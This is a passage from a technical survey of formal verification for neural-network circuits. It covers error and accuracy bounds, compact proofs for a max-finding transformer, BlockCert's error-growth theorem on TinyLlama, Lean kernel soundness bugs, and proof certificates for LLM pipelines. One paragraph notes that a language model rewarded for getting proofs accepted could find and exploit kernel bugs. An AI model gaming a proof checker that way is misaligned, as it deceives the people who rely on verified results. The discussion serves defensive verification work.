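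After the extra training, the largest entry in every column exceeds 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for both arithmetic controllers, so μ is very close to 1. The difficulty is that the same ε must work at every step. Each step may move up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the vector's weight to wrong positions, and in the worst case these losses accumulate. A calculation in exact arithmetic shows that more than half of the weight is still guaranteed to be in the right place for about 5.8 million steps. Since the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length, this is enough to add two numbers of about 1,700 digits consisting only of 1s. Beyond that length, the column figures alone do not provide a guarantee.

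The worst case is probably too pessimistic, since several networks of this type completed the 50-million-step addition even before the extra training. Misplaced weight may rejoin the rest whenever two states lead to the same successor, just as a column with two zeros resets the adding chain. A proof could try to show that this happens often enough on every input, but Papazov and colleagues do not have one.

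Replacing each trained column with one that contains a single 1 and 0s elsewhere would avoid the assumption. The resulting network is the extracted controller in matrix form. As long as the arithmetic handles zeros and ones exactly, its hidden vector stays ideal and ε is 0. The proof would then apply at any length, but to the altered network rather than the trained one.

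## Proving error and accuracy bounds where exact equality fails

A network that gives even one wrong answer in its domain does not equal its specification there, so equality cannot be proved. Many trained networks make such errors. For example, the satisfiability transformer that Palumbo and colleagues studied was right on 99.76% of new formulas. A weaker statement about such a network may still be provable.

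### Error bounds and accuracy bounds

An ε-bound limits how far the circuit's real-valued outputs can be from those of a reference r:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad \lVert f(x) - r(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The reference can be an idealised algorithm, or the network that the circuit came from, as in the work of Hadad and colleagues. An accuracy bound limits how often the decoded answer is wrong:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,\delta(f(x)) = g(x)\,\big] \ge b$$

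Here x is a random input from D, usually with every input equally likely.

An ε-bound implies decoded equality if the reference gives the right answers with a large enough margin. If decoding applies a threshold, ε must be smaller than the reference's distance from it, as it is for the adding cell. If decoding picks the highest score, 2ε must be smaller than the right answer's lead, as in the argument for addition modulo 113.

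The lead is often large on most inputs and small on a few. The ε-bound then gives an accuracy bound, since the circuit must be right wherever the reference is right with a lead above 2ε. If ε is 0.3 and the reference is right with a lead above 0.6 on 97% of inputs, the circuit is right on at least 97%.

Accuracy bounds for individual components are of little use in proofs about larger circuits. Suppose a binary adding cell fails only when both digits and the incoming carry are 1. It is right on seven of its eight inputs, or 87.5%, but a random addition of two 64-digit numbers avoids the failing case only about 0.2% of the time, so a chain of these cells almost always gives a wrong sum.

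### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of K integers from 0 to 63. In the main experiment K is 4, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to test them all. The 151 networks, each trained from a different random seed, were right on 99.92% of sequences on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

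The network has a single attention head and no MLP or normalisation layers. The head gives larger numbers more attention, with each integer getting about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. For the sequence 5, 10, 20, 21, about 77% of the attention goes to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20. The head then raises the score of each number in proportion to the attention it gets. This step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but that matters only when every number in the sequence is that small, which happens in about one in 7,000 sequences.

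Each proof has two parts. A program C reads the weights and returns a number, and a theorem Q states that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights M are:

$$\forall M:\quad C(M) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(M)$$

The theorem needs only one proof, and the program runs once for each network. A checker with a soundness theorem in Lean divides the work the same way, except that it returns true or false. The simplest program runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy. A program that always returns 0 is also valid and requires no computation. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, most of them between these extremes.

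### Proving 95% without running every sequence

One strategy uses only part of the explanation. It is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

1. **Split the scores.** The network is right if every wrong answer scores below the right one. Without an MLP or normalisation, the difference between the two scores is exactly the sum of three parts: a direct part that depends on the last number in the sequence, a part that depends on the positions the head attends to, and a part that depends on the numbers it attends to.
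2. **Bound the easy parts.** The program computes the direct part exactly. The position part is a weighted average of one value per position, so it can't exceed the largest of those values, and the program uses the largest.
3. **Bound the number part.** This is a weighted average too, but replacing it with its largest value would mean assuming that the head ignores the maximum, and the proved accuracy would be 0%. Gross and colleagues instead prove that mixed sequences are never the worst. If two positions hold different smaller numbers x and y, then changing both to x or changing both to y gives a wrong answer at least as good a chance.
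4. **Check the remaining sequences.** By repeating this replacement, the proof reduces every sequence to ones with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number and one other. To cover 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, it is enough to check sequences made from 10, 10, 50 and from 20, 20, 50, each followed by 30. Another theorem shows that two orders suffice, with the copies of the smaller number in the positions that the head favours most or least.
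5. **Count.** Take the sequences that end in 30, contain 50 once as their maximum, and have two other numbers below 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 of them. If 48 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the check, the program counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences as correct. It treats the other 588 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

For K = 4, this leaves 178,816 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million sequences. The proved accuracy averages 95.3% over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 34 million, compared with 2⁴⁷ for running every sequence. The second figure looks too high, since a direct count gives about 2¹⁶ operations per sequence, or 2⁴⁰ in total. Even against that lower total, the proof reduces the number of operations by a factor of more than 30,000.

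The cubic strategy is more useful for longer sequences, where it is impossible to run the network on every one. There are 2¹²⁰ sequences of length 20 when each entry is one of 64 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them with the same 64 numbers and K equal to 5, 10 or 20. For these, the strategy proved lower bounds on accuracy that averaged 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, and each proof took under two minutes.

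The count also identifies the sequences it covers. The network always gives the right answer on those sequences, so the accuracy bound includes a theorem of decoded equality on a smaller domain. That domain is awkward to describe because it depends on which numbers passed the check, but anyone can look up whether a particular sequence belongs to it.

### Why small leftover errors weaken short proofs

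The cubic strategy still goes through every combination of a maximum, a last number and a third number. The other 100 strategies avoid this by considering two numbers at a time and assuming the worst about the rest. Taking the worst case of each term separately can make the bound much looser. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −63, because y is smallest at y = 0 and −y is smallest at y = 63. One technique reduces this loss by moving the shared part of the two terms into a single calculation. It raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the networks.

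| Strategy | Estimated operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a simplified account of attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on what the account omits | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two rows use more of the explanation. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one component dominates the product. This component, which gives larger numbers more attention, has a strength of 7,440 in the most closely examined network, compared with 15 for the next component. A short proof can describe attention with a few such components and then bound the rest.

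What remains looks like noise, and in the actual product it is harmless. Before the final scaling, going up by one number changes the attention score by about 7, and the leftover part changes it by at most 1.85. But finding that figure requires multiplying the matrices in full, which is the work that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. The cheaper methods give larger bounds:

| Method | Largest possible effect | Equivalent difference between numbers |
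|---|---|---|
| Multiply all the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the head attends more to a number six below the maximum than to the maximum itself. A bound of 2,732 is too loose to rule this out for any number below the maximum, since the numbers only go up to 63.

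These bounds grow because a proof has to allow for the case where all the errors have the same sign. If 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.6, but in the worst case it is 3.2. Errors can reinforce each other again at each further multiplication. To rule this out, a proof must either give a reason why it doesn't happen or include the full calculation, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. In effect, a proof sets every unexplained part of the network to its most damaging value, which is a harsher test than replacing it with zero or its mean.

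### No proof assistant checked these bounds

Gross and colleagues call their results formal proofs, but they did not use a proof assistant. They wrote the theorems as ordinary mathematics and ran the programs as floating-point code. They give a full written proof for the cubic strategy but only sketch a proof of the theorem behind the strategies that need less computation. They state the theorems for real numbers and leave the difference between real and floating-point results to future work.

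A kernel-checked version of the cubic bound looks possible. Someone would have to formalise the theorem, including the argument about mixed sequences, and run tens of millions of operations in the kernel. The program would also need upper and lower bounds on the exponentials in the attention weights.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general method for judging explanations of networks, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples. An explanation does well if it gives a high bound from a short proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this idea. When a proof strategy keeps only the main component of attention, the bound tends to be higher for networks where that component is more dominant. For one group of these strategies, the component's dominance accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound between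 networks.

### How errors grow from one block to the next

The transformers in that study have one layer, whereas language models have dozens. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) addresses the errors that build up across layers with a theorem about ε-bounds and reports a Lean 4 proof of the theorem.

The theorem depends on how much a function can magnify a difference between its inputs. A function B has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and y,

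$$\lVert B(x) - B(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

For example, the trained adding cell has a Lipschitz constant of 1.03, because that is the steepest slope of its graph.

Let F be a model that applies the blocks B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁ in order, and let F̂ be the model made of their replacements B̂ᵢ. Suppose that for every input x, each replacement is within εᵢ of its original, and that both have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Then for every x,

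$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1} L_j$$

Each block's error therefore counts once, multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. To prove this, let eᵢ be the distance between the two computations after i blocks. The next block magnifies the existing distance by at most Lᵢ and adds an error of at most εᵢ:

$$e_{i+1} \le L_i\,e_i + \varepsilon_i$$

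Both computations start from the same input, so e₀ is 0. With three blocks that each have an error of 0.01 and a constant of 2, the bound is 0.01 after the first block, 0.03 after the second and 0.07 after the third. The error grew in the same way in the chain of adding cells that passed on its raw carry, with a constant of 1.03 and an error of 0.0206 per column.

The result depends far more on the constants than on the errors. The next table keeps every error at 0.01:

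| Lipschitz constant of each block | Bound after 3 blocks | Bound after 22 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.0475 | about 150 |
| 2 | 0.07 | about 41,943 |

### BlockCert's measurements on TinyLlama

Andric applied the method to three language models, mainly TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. For each block, the software runs the model on some prompts and records the block's inputs and outputs. It then builds a replacement and saves its measurements and hashes of the weights and other data in a file called a certificate. A separate program can reload everything and confirm the hashes and measurements. A block passes if its replacement reproduces at least 94% of the token vectors to within a small tolerance and meets a similar test on the model's loss.

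In these experiments, the replacements copy the original blocks' weights. Andric did no fitting, pruning or simplification, so a replacement differs from its original only because two programs that carry out the same operations produce slightly different numbers. The replacement is not a circuit in the sense of a smaller part that does one task, and Andric did not compare it with a specification.

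This makes the main result less surprising. When Andric replaced all 22 blocks, TinyLlama's perplexity on ten test prompts stayed at 253.1618, with a change of about 0.00006. The agreement is good evidence that the second program implements the model correctly, which is useful for making a formal copy of it, but it does not show that anyone has found a simpler mechanism inside the model.

In a separate replay with selected blocks replaced, the vectors passed between layers differed by about 0.38 on average and by at most 2.13. To compare this with the theorem, Andric estimated Lipschitz constants for five blocks. The estimates combine a calculation from the attention weights with bounds that the verifier auto-LiRPA computed for the MLP layers.

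| Block | Reported error | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 |

Andric acknowledges that these constants make the theorem's bound many orders of magnitude larger than the observed difference. Even if every block had a constant of 160,000, the smallest of the five, the error in block 0 alone would add about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound.

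The real magnification seems to be much smaller. In another experiment, Andric reduced the output of block 15's MLP to a third of its normal size to see whether TinyLlama would refuse more harmful requests. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final vector by up to 42.23, about ten times as much, which works out to a factor of about 1.5 for each of the six later blocks. But this estimate comes from a few prompts, and even a constant of 1.5 would turn an error of 0.01 in each of 22 blocks into a bound of about 150.

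The theorem's premises are not established for TinyLlama either. They require an error limit and a Lipschitz constant that hold for every input. Andric measured the errors on two sets of prompts, with 90 and 251 tokens, and the verifier's bounds on the MLP layers hold only within a distance of 1 from a chosen point. The errors in the table may not be the largest measured. The paper calls them worst cases, but the values for blocks 5 and 15 match the mean errors it reports elsewhere. If the tolerance was 0.01, as in the paper's example, about 5% of the tokens in block 5 had errors above 0.01, so the table's 0.0066 can't be the maximum.

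Andric states that the certificates are measurements and that the guarantee for the whole model is conditional. By this account, Lean checked a general statement about functions with given errors and constants. Ordinary Python code produced the numbers for TinyLlama, and the Lean proof does not contain the model's weights.

### Weak proofs and strong measurements

Someone who will only give the network random sequences learns more about its average accuracy from sampling than from a proof. With a million random sequences, the chance that the estimate exceeds the true accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points is less than 1 in 2,000. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimated an average accuracy of 99.5% by sampling and proved that it was at least 88.4%.

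The proof is more useful when the inputs may not be random. A sample gives no guarantee for sequences outside it, so an opponent who chooses the inputs could make the network fail every time. The proof guarantees the answer on each sequence it covers. It can also give a bound for any other mixture of sequences, because the program checks sequences in separate groups that can be weighted differently. That bound may be poor if the new mixture favours groups that failed the check.

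A low accuracy bound can result from a weak proof, so it is not evidence of a bad network. All the networks in question were nearly perfect, and the bound rose from 34.9% to 70.2% entirely because the proof improved. A measured failure does establish that the network makes errors.

Sampling is weaker than proving an ε-bound over all inputs, because an untested input could have a much larger error. A proved bound must still be small enough to be useful. For TinyLlama, an error bound of 10¹⁰⁶ would not guarantee that even one next-word prediction stays the same, even if every premise were true. The measured difference of 2.13 applies only to the prompts Andric tried. A useful theorem would need much smaller constants, probably proved for a restricted set of inputs.

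Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case and assuming that unexplained errors don't reinforce one another unless there is a reason to think they do. This could bring the bounds much closer to the measurements. A proof assistant could check the calculation, but the assumption about the errors would remain unproved.

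## What must still be trusted after the kernel accepts the proof

Even if Lean accepts both theorems about the adding cell, one for a single column and one for numbers of any length, a program that uses the cell can still print a wrong sum. The theorems guarantee the program's answers only if everything in the trusted base is correct: the logic, the kernel, the theorem statements, the copied weights, the code around the cell, the compiler and hardware, and the choice of specification. Any of these can be wrong without Lean reporting an error.

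### The logic and its axioms

Most mathematics in Lean relies on its three standard axioms:

- `propext`: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone builds a new type by treating related values of an old type as the same, related values really do become equal. Lean's library builds the real numbers this way.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one value, Lean may pick one without computing it. Together with the other two axioms, this implies that every statement is either true or false.

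If these axioms contradicted Lean's other rules, Lean could prove anything, including that a broken cell adds correctly. Such a contradiction is very unlikely, because Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that the logic of Lean 3, most of which Lean 4 kept, is consistent as long as ordinary set theory remains consistent when we also assume that certain very large infinite sets exist. Anyone still in doubt can prove the adding cell's eight cases again in Isabelle, which uses a different logic.

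Axioms that users add are a bigger risk. In the integer form of the cell, a carry of 1 corresponds to 10,000, so someone might assume that the output never goes above that:

```
axiom carry_le (s : Fin 4) : carryInt s.val ≤ 10000
```

The cell outputs 10,506 when s is 2, so the axiom is false. Lean accepts the axiom anyway, and will also accept a proof that uses it to conclude that the cell gets every carry wrong.

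The word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. Lean gives a warning and fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement. This is convenient during development, but a theorem that looks finished may depend on a lemma in another file whose proof is still `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` goes through everything a theorem uses and lists the axioms it finds:

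```
#print axioms addBits_correct
-- 'addBits_correct' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
```

This output would mean that part of the proof is missing. For a complete proof, the list should contain at most the three standard axioms. The command would also list `carry_le` and any axioms added by compiled evaluation.

A Lean project can contain no `sorry` and still rely on unproved axioms. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained with LeJEPA to represent data such as images recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to a rotation. They report that Lean verified all their proofs, given some background results that they added as axioms. These axioms cover Hermite polynomials, spectral theory, standard results that Lean's library has in a different form, facts about matrices and averages,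 and a statement about the expected cost of plans.

One of their theorems limits the recovery error. Let M be the linear part of the representation, W the size of its nonlinear part and Q a rotation. Let D measure how far training fell short of its alignment goal, and ε how far the outputs are from having the ideal spread. The argument has three steps:

$$W \le D, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert M-Q\rVert^2 + W, \qquad \lVert M-Q\rVert \le \varepsilon + W$$

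Together the three steps show that the error is at most D + (ε + D)². Lean checks the argument for the first step, starting from the axioms about Hermite polynomials, and the algebra that combines all three. The second and third steps are axioms. Both are true and have short proofs on paper, and Klindt and colleagues publish a complete list of their assumptions. But the third step is specific to this argument, and if they had got it wrong, Lean would still have accepted the final bound.

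### The kernel's code

The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but it still has bugs. In July 2026, people found several ways to make it accept false statements.

The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

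The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if a value can contain, for example, a list of other values of the same type. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type, but it had failed to check some of the arguments in the part it replaced. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections* explains that a file could therefore make the kernel accept a value of one type as a value of an unrelated type, and so prove `False`. The proof used no axioms, so `#print axioms` would not have shown anything suspicious.

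Checking the proof again with a separately written program offers some protection against kernel bugs, because any disagreement points to a bug in one of the two checkers. Two such programs are nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. He reported in 2024 that Lean4Lean could check Lean's entire mathematical library, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because Lean4Lean is a Lean program, people can also prove theorems about it, and the project aims to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. Such a proof would not cover the official kernel, which is written in C++.

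The Collatz file got past two checkers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, nanoda did not have the other checker's bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Independent checkers work well against honest mistakes, which would have to trigger a different bug in each checker to go unnoticed, but less well against a person or program looking for bugs, who can write one file that exploits them all.

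For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool named comparator. It takes a theorem statement that a person has reviewed, and checks in a sandbox whether the submitted proof really proves it. This prevents attacks that depend on running code in the same process as the kernel. The release notes for July and August 2026 state which of the soundness bugs could get past it:

| Fixed in | Fault in the kernel | Could it get past comparator? |
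|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | a definition marked "opaque" could contain an undefined variable | no |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | some arguments in nested inductive types went unchecked | yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | the kernel could fail to recognise that a type was a statement | yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | a user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names | no |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | a fault in the module system | no |

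The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* notes that also running an external checker can catch bugs that comparator misses. An honest proof about the adding cell is unlikely to trigger these bugs, since it uses only Booleans, integers and lists. The risk is greater when a language model writes the proof, because one rewarded for getting proofs accepted could find such a bug without anyone intending it. Models already help people find such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* records that Patrick Hulin discovered the first bug in the table with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

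Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead the user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks next to a few lines of nonsense. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts substrings, which was fixed in a preview of version 4.34.0. Exporting an important proof and checking it again is safer than relying on the editor's display.

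### The statement and its definitions

The kernel checks that a proof matches its statement, but only a reader can tell whether the statement means what it should. Suppose someone adds a condition to the adding cell's theorem so that it covers only inputs whose three bits add up to 4. No such inputs exist, so the theorem is true of every possible cell, and Lean will accept a proof of it. `#print axioms` will not report the condition, because it is part of the statement rather than an axiom.

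*An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of the theory of quantum neural networks, which are adjustable circuits for quantum computers. An AI agent wrote most of the proofs. A later review found a theorem that assumed an identity for circuits of every size, although the same library contained a counterexample at one size. The researchers deleted the theorem and repaired a definition that required something impossible of the operations it was meant to describe. Proving in Lean that at least one example satisfies all of a theorem's conditions can help catch such errors.

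Jing and colleagues separate the checks that a machine can do from those it can't. Whenever anyone changes the library, scripts confirm that 62 main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. People reviewed 33 statements by hand and wrote a note for each on how the formal version represents the original claim. The axiom rule also led the researchers to avoid compiled evaluation in one finite calculation. `decide` couldn't handle the calculation directly because it involved the real number 1/√2, so they represented each number as a + b√2 with fractions a and b, and `decide` then worked.

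Reviewing statements is harder when the definitions are new. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proves that a common type of SAT solver needs an enormous number of steps to show that (xy)z = x(yz) for long binary numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, wrote the Lean version. Lean had no established library for this subject, so the model also had to define circuits, multipliers and the kind of proofs these solvers produce. Liew inspected the definitions but warns that they may contain errors. For example, the main theorem covers all multipliers with a certain property, so it would be vacuously true if an error in the definition meant that no multiplier had that property. The paper rules this out for the written definition by proving that two standard designs have the property. Formal versions of those proofs would rule it out for the Lean definition.

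Language models have made it quick to produce formal proofs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, GPT-5.6 Sol spent over nine and a half hours developing theorems and then 22 minutes formalising the core results. The log of the run includes stalled searches and a wrong explanation that the model repeated before correcting it. Neither affects the accepted proofs, because the kernel checked them. A Lean expert still had to check that each formal statement had the intended meaning, assumptions and scope. The researchers mention comparator as a future improvement. It would stop a model from changing a reviewed statement unnoticed, but people would still have to get the statement right.

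The adding cell requires very little trust. Its definitions are a few lines long and use only standard types, so a careful reader can check them in minutes.

### The weights, the loop and the machine

A theorem about the cell's weights remains true after someone retrains the network, but it doesn't describe the new weights. If retraining changed the first output weight from 1.03 to 0.48, the output at s = 2 would be 0.4896, and the cell would miss the carry. A program can guard against this by hashing the weight file at startup and exiting if the hash differs from the one recorded in the proof.

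The code around the cell can be wrong too. `addBits` takes the lowest digit first. Suppose a program passes 011 and 001 (3 and 1) in the usual written order and reads the answer the same way. The cells correctly add 6 and 4 to get 10, but the program prints 0101, which is 5 instead of 4. A single test would expose this mistake, but other errors in hand-written loops, such as passing on raw carries, show up less often. The best protection is to write the loop and the input conversion in Lean, so that the theorem covers them, and to test whatever remains outside against ordinary addition.

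The compiler, the runtime (the code a compiled program relies on while it runs) and the hardware below the loop must also be trusted. A commenter on Hacker News describes an article about two bugs in a compression library that had been proved correct in Lean. The article's author found no errors in the proved code, but one of the bugs was in Lean's runtime, where a program could write past the end of its memory. Hardware can also fail. If a fault flipped the sign of the stored weight 1.03, the cell would never produce a carry. The cell has only eight possible inputs, so a device can test them all at startup. For a larger network, the best available check may be to compare its outputs with those from a different machine.

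In August 2026, Lean 4.33.0 slightly narrowed the gap between proof and hardware by adding a definition of the operations on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. The kernel previously couldn't compute with these numbers, but it can now prove, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in this arithmetic. Compiled programs still use the native operations, which the developers have compared with the definition on a standard set of test cases but have not proved to match it.

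### The specification and the intended task

The other bug in the compression library was a gap in the specification. The proof was correct, but the specification did not rule out a way of making the program unavailable. The adding cell's specification has similar gaps. It covers adding whole numbers but not negative ones, and it sets no limit on how long an addition may take.

A specification can also be too weak for its task. One way to find out is to break the circuit on purpose and see whether the theorem can still be proved. For example, a cell that always carries shows that the column equation alone is too weak. It also helps to prove that every input has exactly one acceptable answer. Neither check can show that the user wanted a different operation. Someone who knows the task has to read the specification to catch that, preferably someone who did not write it.

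### A trust boundary around a language model

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes a way to make such assumptions explicit. The language model stays on one side of a "trust boundary", and Lean never verifies it. When the model's output becomes structured data, such as a list of claims or a proposed action, a Lean certificate can prove something about what the surrounding software does with that data. A certificate c is valid if the kernel accepts it and

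$$\mathrm{axioms}(c) \subseteq \{\texttt{propext},\ \texttt{Classical.choice},\ \texttt{Quot.sound}\} \cup A$$

where A is the certificate's own published list of additional assumptions. Koomullil sorts all of them into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | `propext` | no, they are part of the logic |
| Mathematical placeholders | a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | yes, with more work |
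| Cryptographic assumptions | nobody can find two files with the same hash | only in part |
| Judgements by models or people | two sentences have the same meaning | no |

(The paper is more optimistic about the third tier, which it expects to disappear once someone formalises the hash function. But a formal definition of SHA-256 would not prove that collisions are hard to find.)

One certificate concerns answers based on retrieved documents. Software splits the answer into claims, and a model scores how strongly each document supports or contradicts each claim. Let W⁺, W⁻ and W^± be the weighted shares of claims that are supported, contradicted, or both. The system releases the answer only if

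$$W^+ \ge \theta_e \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^- + W^{\pm} \le \theta_r$$

for chosen thresholds. Lean can prove that the system applied this rule correctly to the scores. It can't prove that the scores are right. Suppose an answer claims that a patient's kidney function is within the safe range for a drug, and the drug's own label contradicts this. If the scoring model misses the contradiction, the system may release the answer with a valid certificate.

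In a test on a public set of questions, the rule caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of answers to catch them all. These figures come from the fifth version of the test protocol, after revisions to the hypotheses.

An empty axiom list is no evidence that a specification is adequate, as Koomullil acknowledges. One system uses certificates for the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a file. The certificates' proofs use no axioms, not even the standard three, yet the system blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions in a test. The rest got through because the conditions that people had written did not cover them. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%.

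Cryptographic axioms need careful wording. For example, the statement that no two files share a hash is false, because there are more possible files than hashes, and adding it to Lean as an axiom would make every statement provable. Lean has checked the paper's theorem about how errors pass through two stages of a pipeline, but not the version for any number of stages, which is only written down.

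It would be useful to sort the claims about a circuit in the same way. The theorem about the adding cell relies only on the first tier, and the link to the weight file relies on a cryptographic assumption. The claims that the cell accounts for the larger network's behaviour and that its specification fits the task would be stated openly as judgements or measurements.

### Whether such a proof is still worth having

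With this many assumptions left over, the proof adds only a little for a single adding cell. A short Python script that tries all eight inputs would be almost as convincing as the theorem.

The objection is much weaker for the chain of cells, because the theorem covers every pair of 64-digit numbers and no script can try them all. The proof rules out a forgotten case, a slip in the induction, and a carry that goes wrong only after 50 columns. Someone still has to read about a dozen lines of definitions and check how the program passes digits to the cells, but people can look for those errors directly.

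A kernel-checked proof also removes the need to trust whatever found the proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a leading SMT solver, could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs. If the kernel checks the solver's certificate, a wrong answer of this kind makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem. The kernel can have bugs too, but thousands of projects use the same one, so a fix for one user benefits them all.

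Formalising an argument can also expose mistakes. Jing and colleagues list eight corrections and clarifications that came from the formalisation. In one, a general formula failed for a particular small algebra, and in another, multiplying matrices in the natural order gave the wrong result.

The objection is strongest when most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. In BlockCert, Lean checked the general theorem about error growth, but the premises about TinyLlama were measurements on a few hundred tokens. Showing that a circuit explains a language model's behaviour is often harder than proving that the circuit meets its specification, and the proof does not make the explanation easier to establish.

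### What was proved, computed, measured and assumed

The table compares the main cases. In the cases that involve a trained network, no kernel checked a theorem that both contains the trained weights and compares the circuit with a specification.

| Case | Proved by a kernel | Shown by a solver or verifier | Computed by ordinary code | Measured | Assumed, or argued only in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
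| Adding cell with decoded carries (constructed example) | all eight cases and sums of any length can be | – | – | – | the match with a running program |
| Nanda and colleagues, addition modulo 113 | – | – | – | loss on all pairs, fit of the cosine formula | – |
| Hadad and colleagues, image circuits | – | circuit stays close to the network near chosen images | – | how often sampled circuits hold up | the verifier is sound |
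| Ladner and Althoff, stand-ins for layers | steps added to an existing verifier | largest error within one layer | – | changes in the strongest features | the existing verifier is sound |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, altered GPT-2-scale model | – | – | four properties on 1,280 prompts, in exact fractions | answers of the full altered model | the checking program and weight export are correct |
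| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, networks written by a language model | – | some large domains, such as chess positions | every input in smaller domains | – | the theorem about exact float32 arithmetic |
| Carry-save multiplication | the induction, as its entrants report | – | all local patterns for the main cells | competition score | the program feeds the cells correctly |
| Papazov and colleagues, extracted controllers | – | – | 50 to 1,509 local checks per controller | runs of up to 50 million steps | the inductions, and that the network always follows the controller |
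| Gross and colleagues, largest number | – | – | lower bounds on accuracy, in floating point | accuracy on random sequences | the theorems behind the bounds, and that rounding is harmless |
| BlockCert, TinyLlama | general theorem about error growth | limits on some layers near chosen points | – | errors on selected prompts | the error limits hold for every input |
| Koomullil, language-model pipelines | rules applied to the model's structured output | – | – | contradictions caught, actions blocked | the judgements of models and people |
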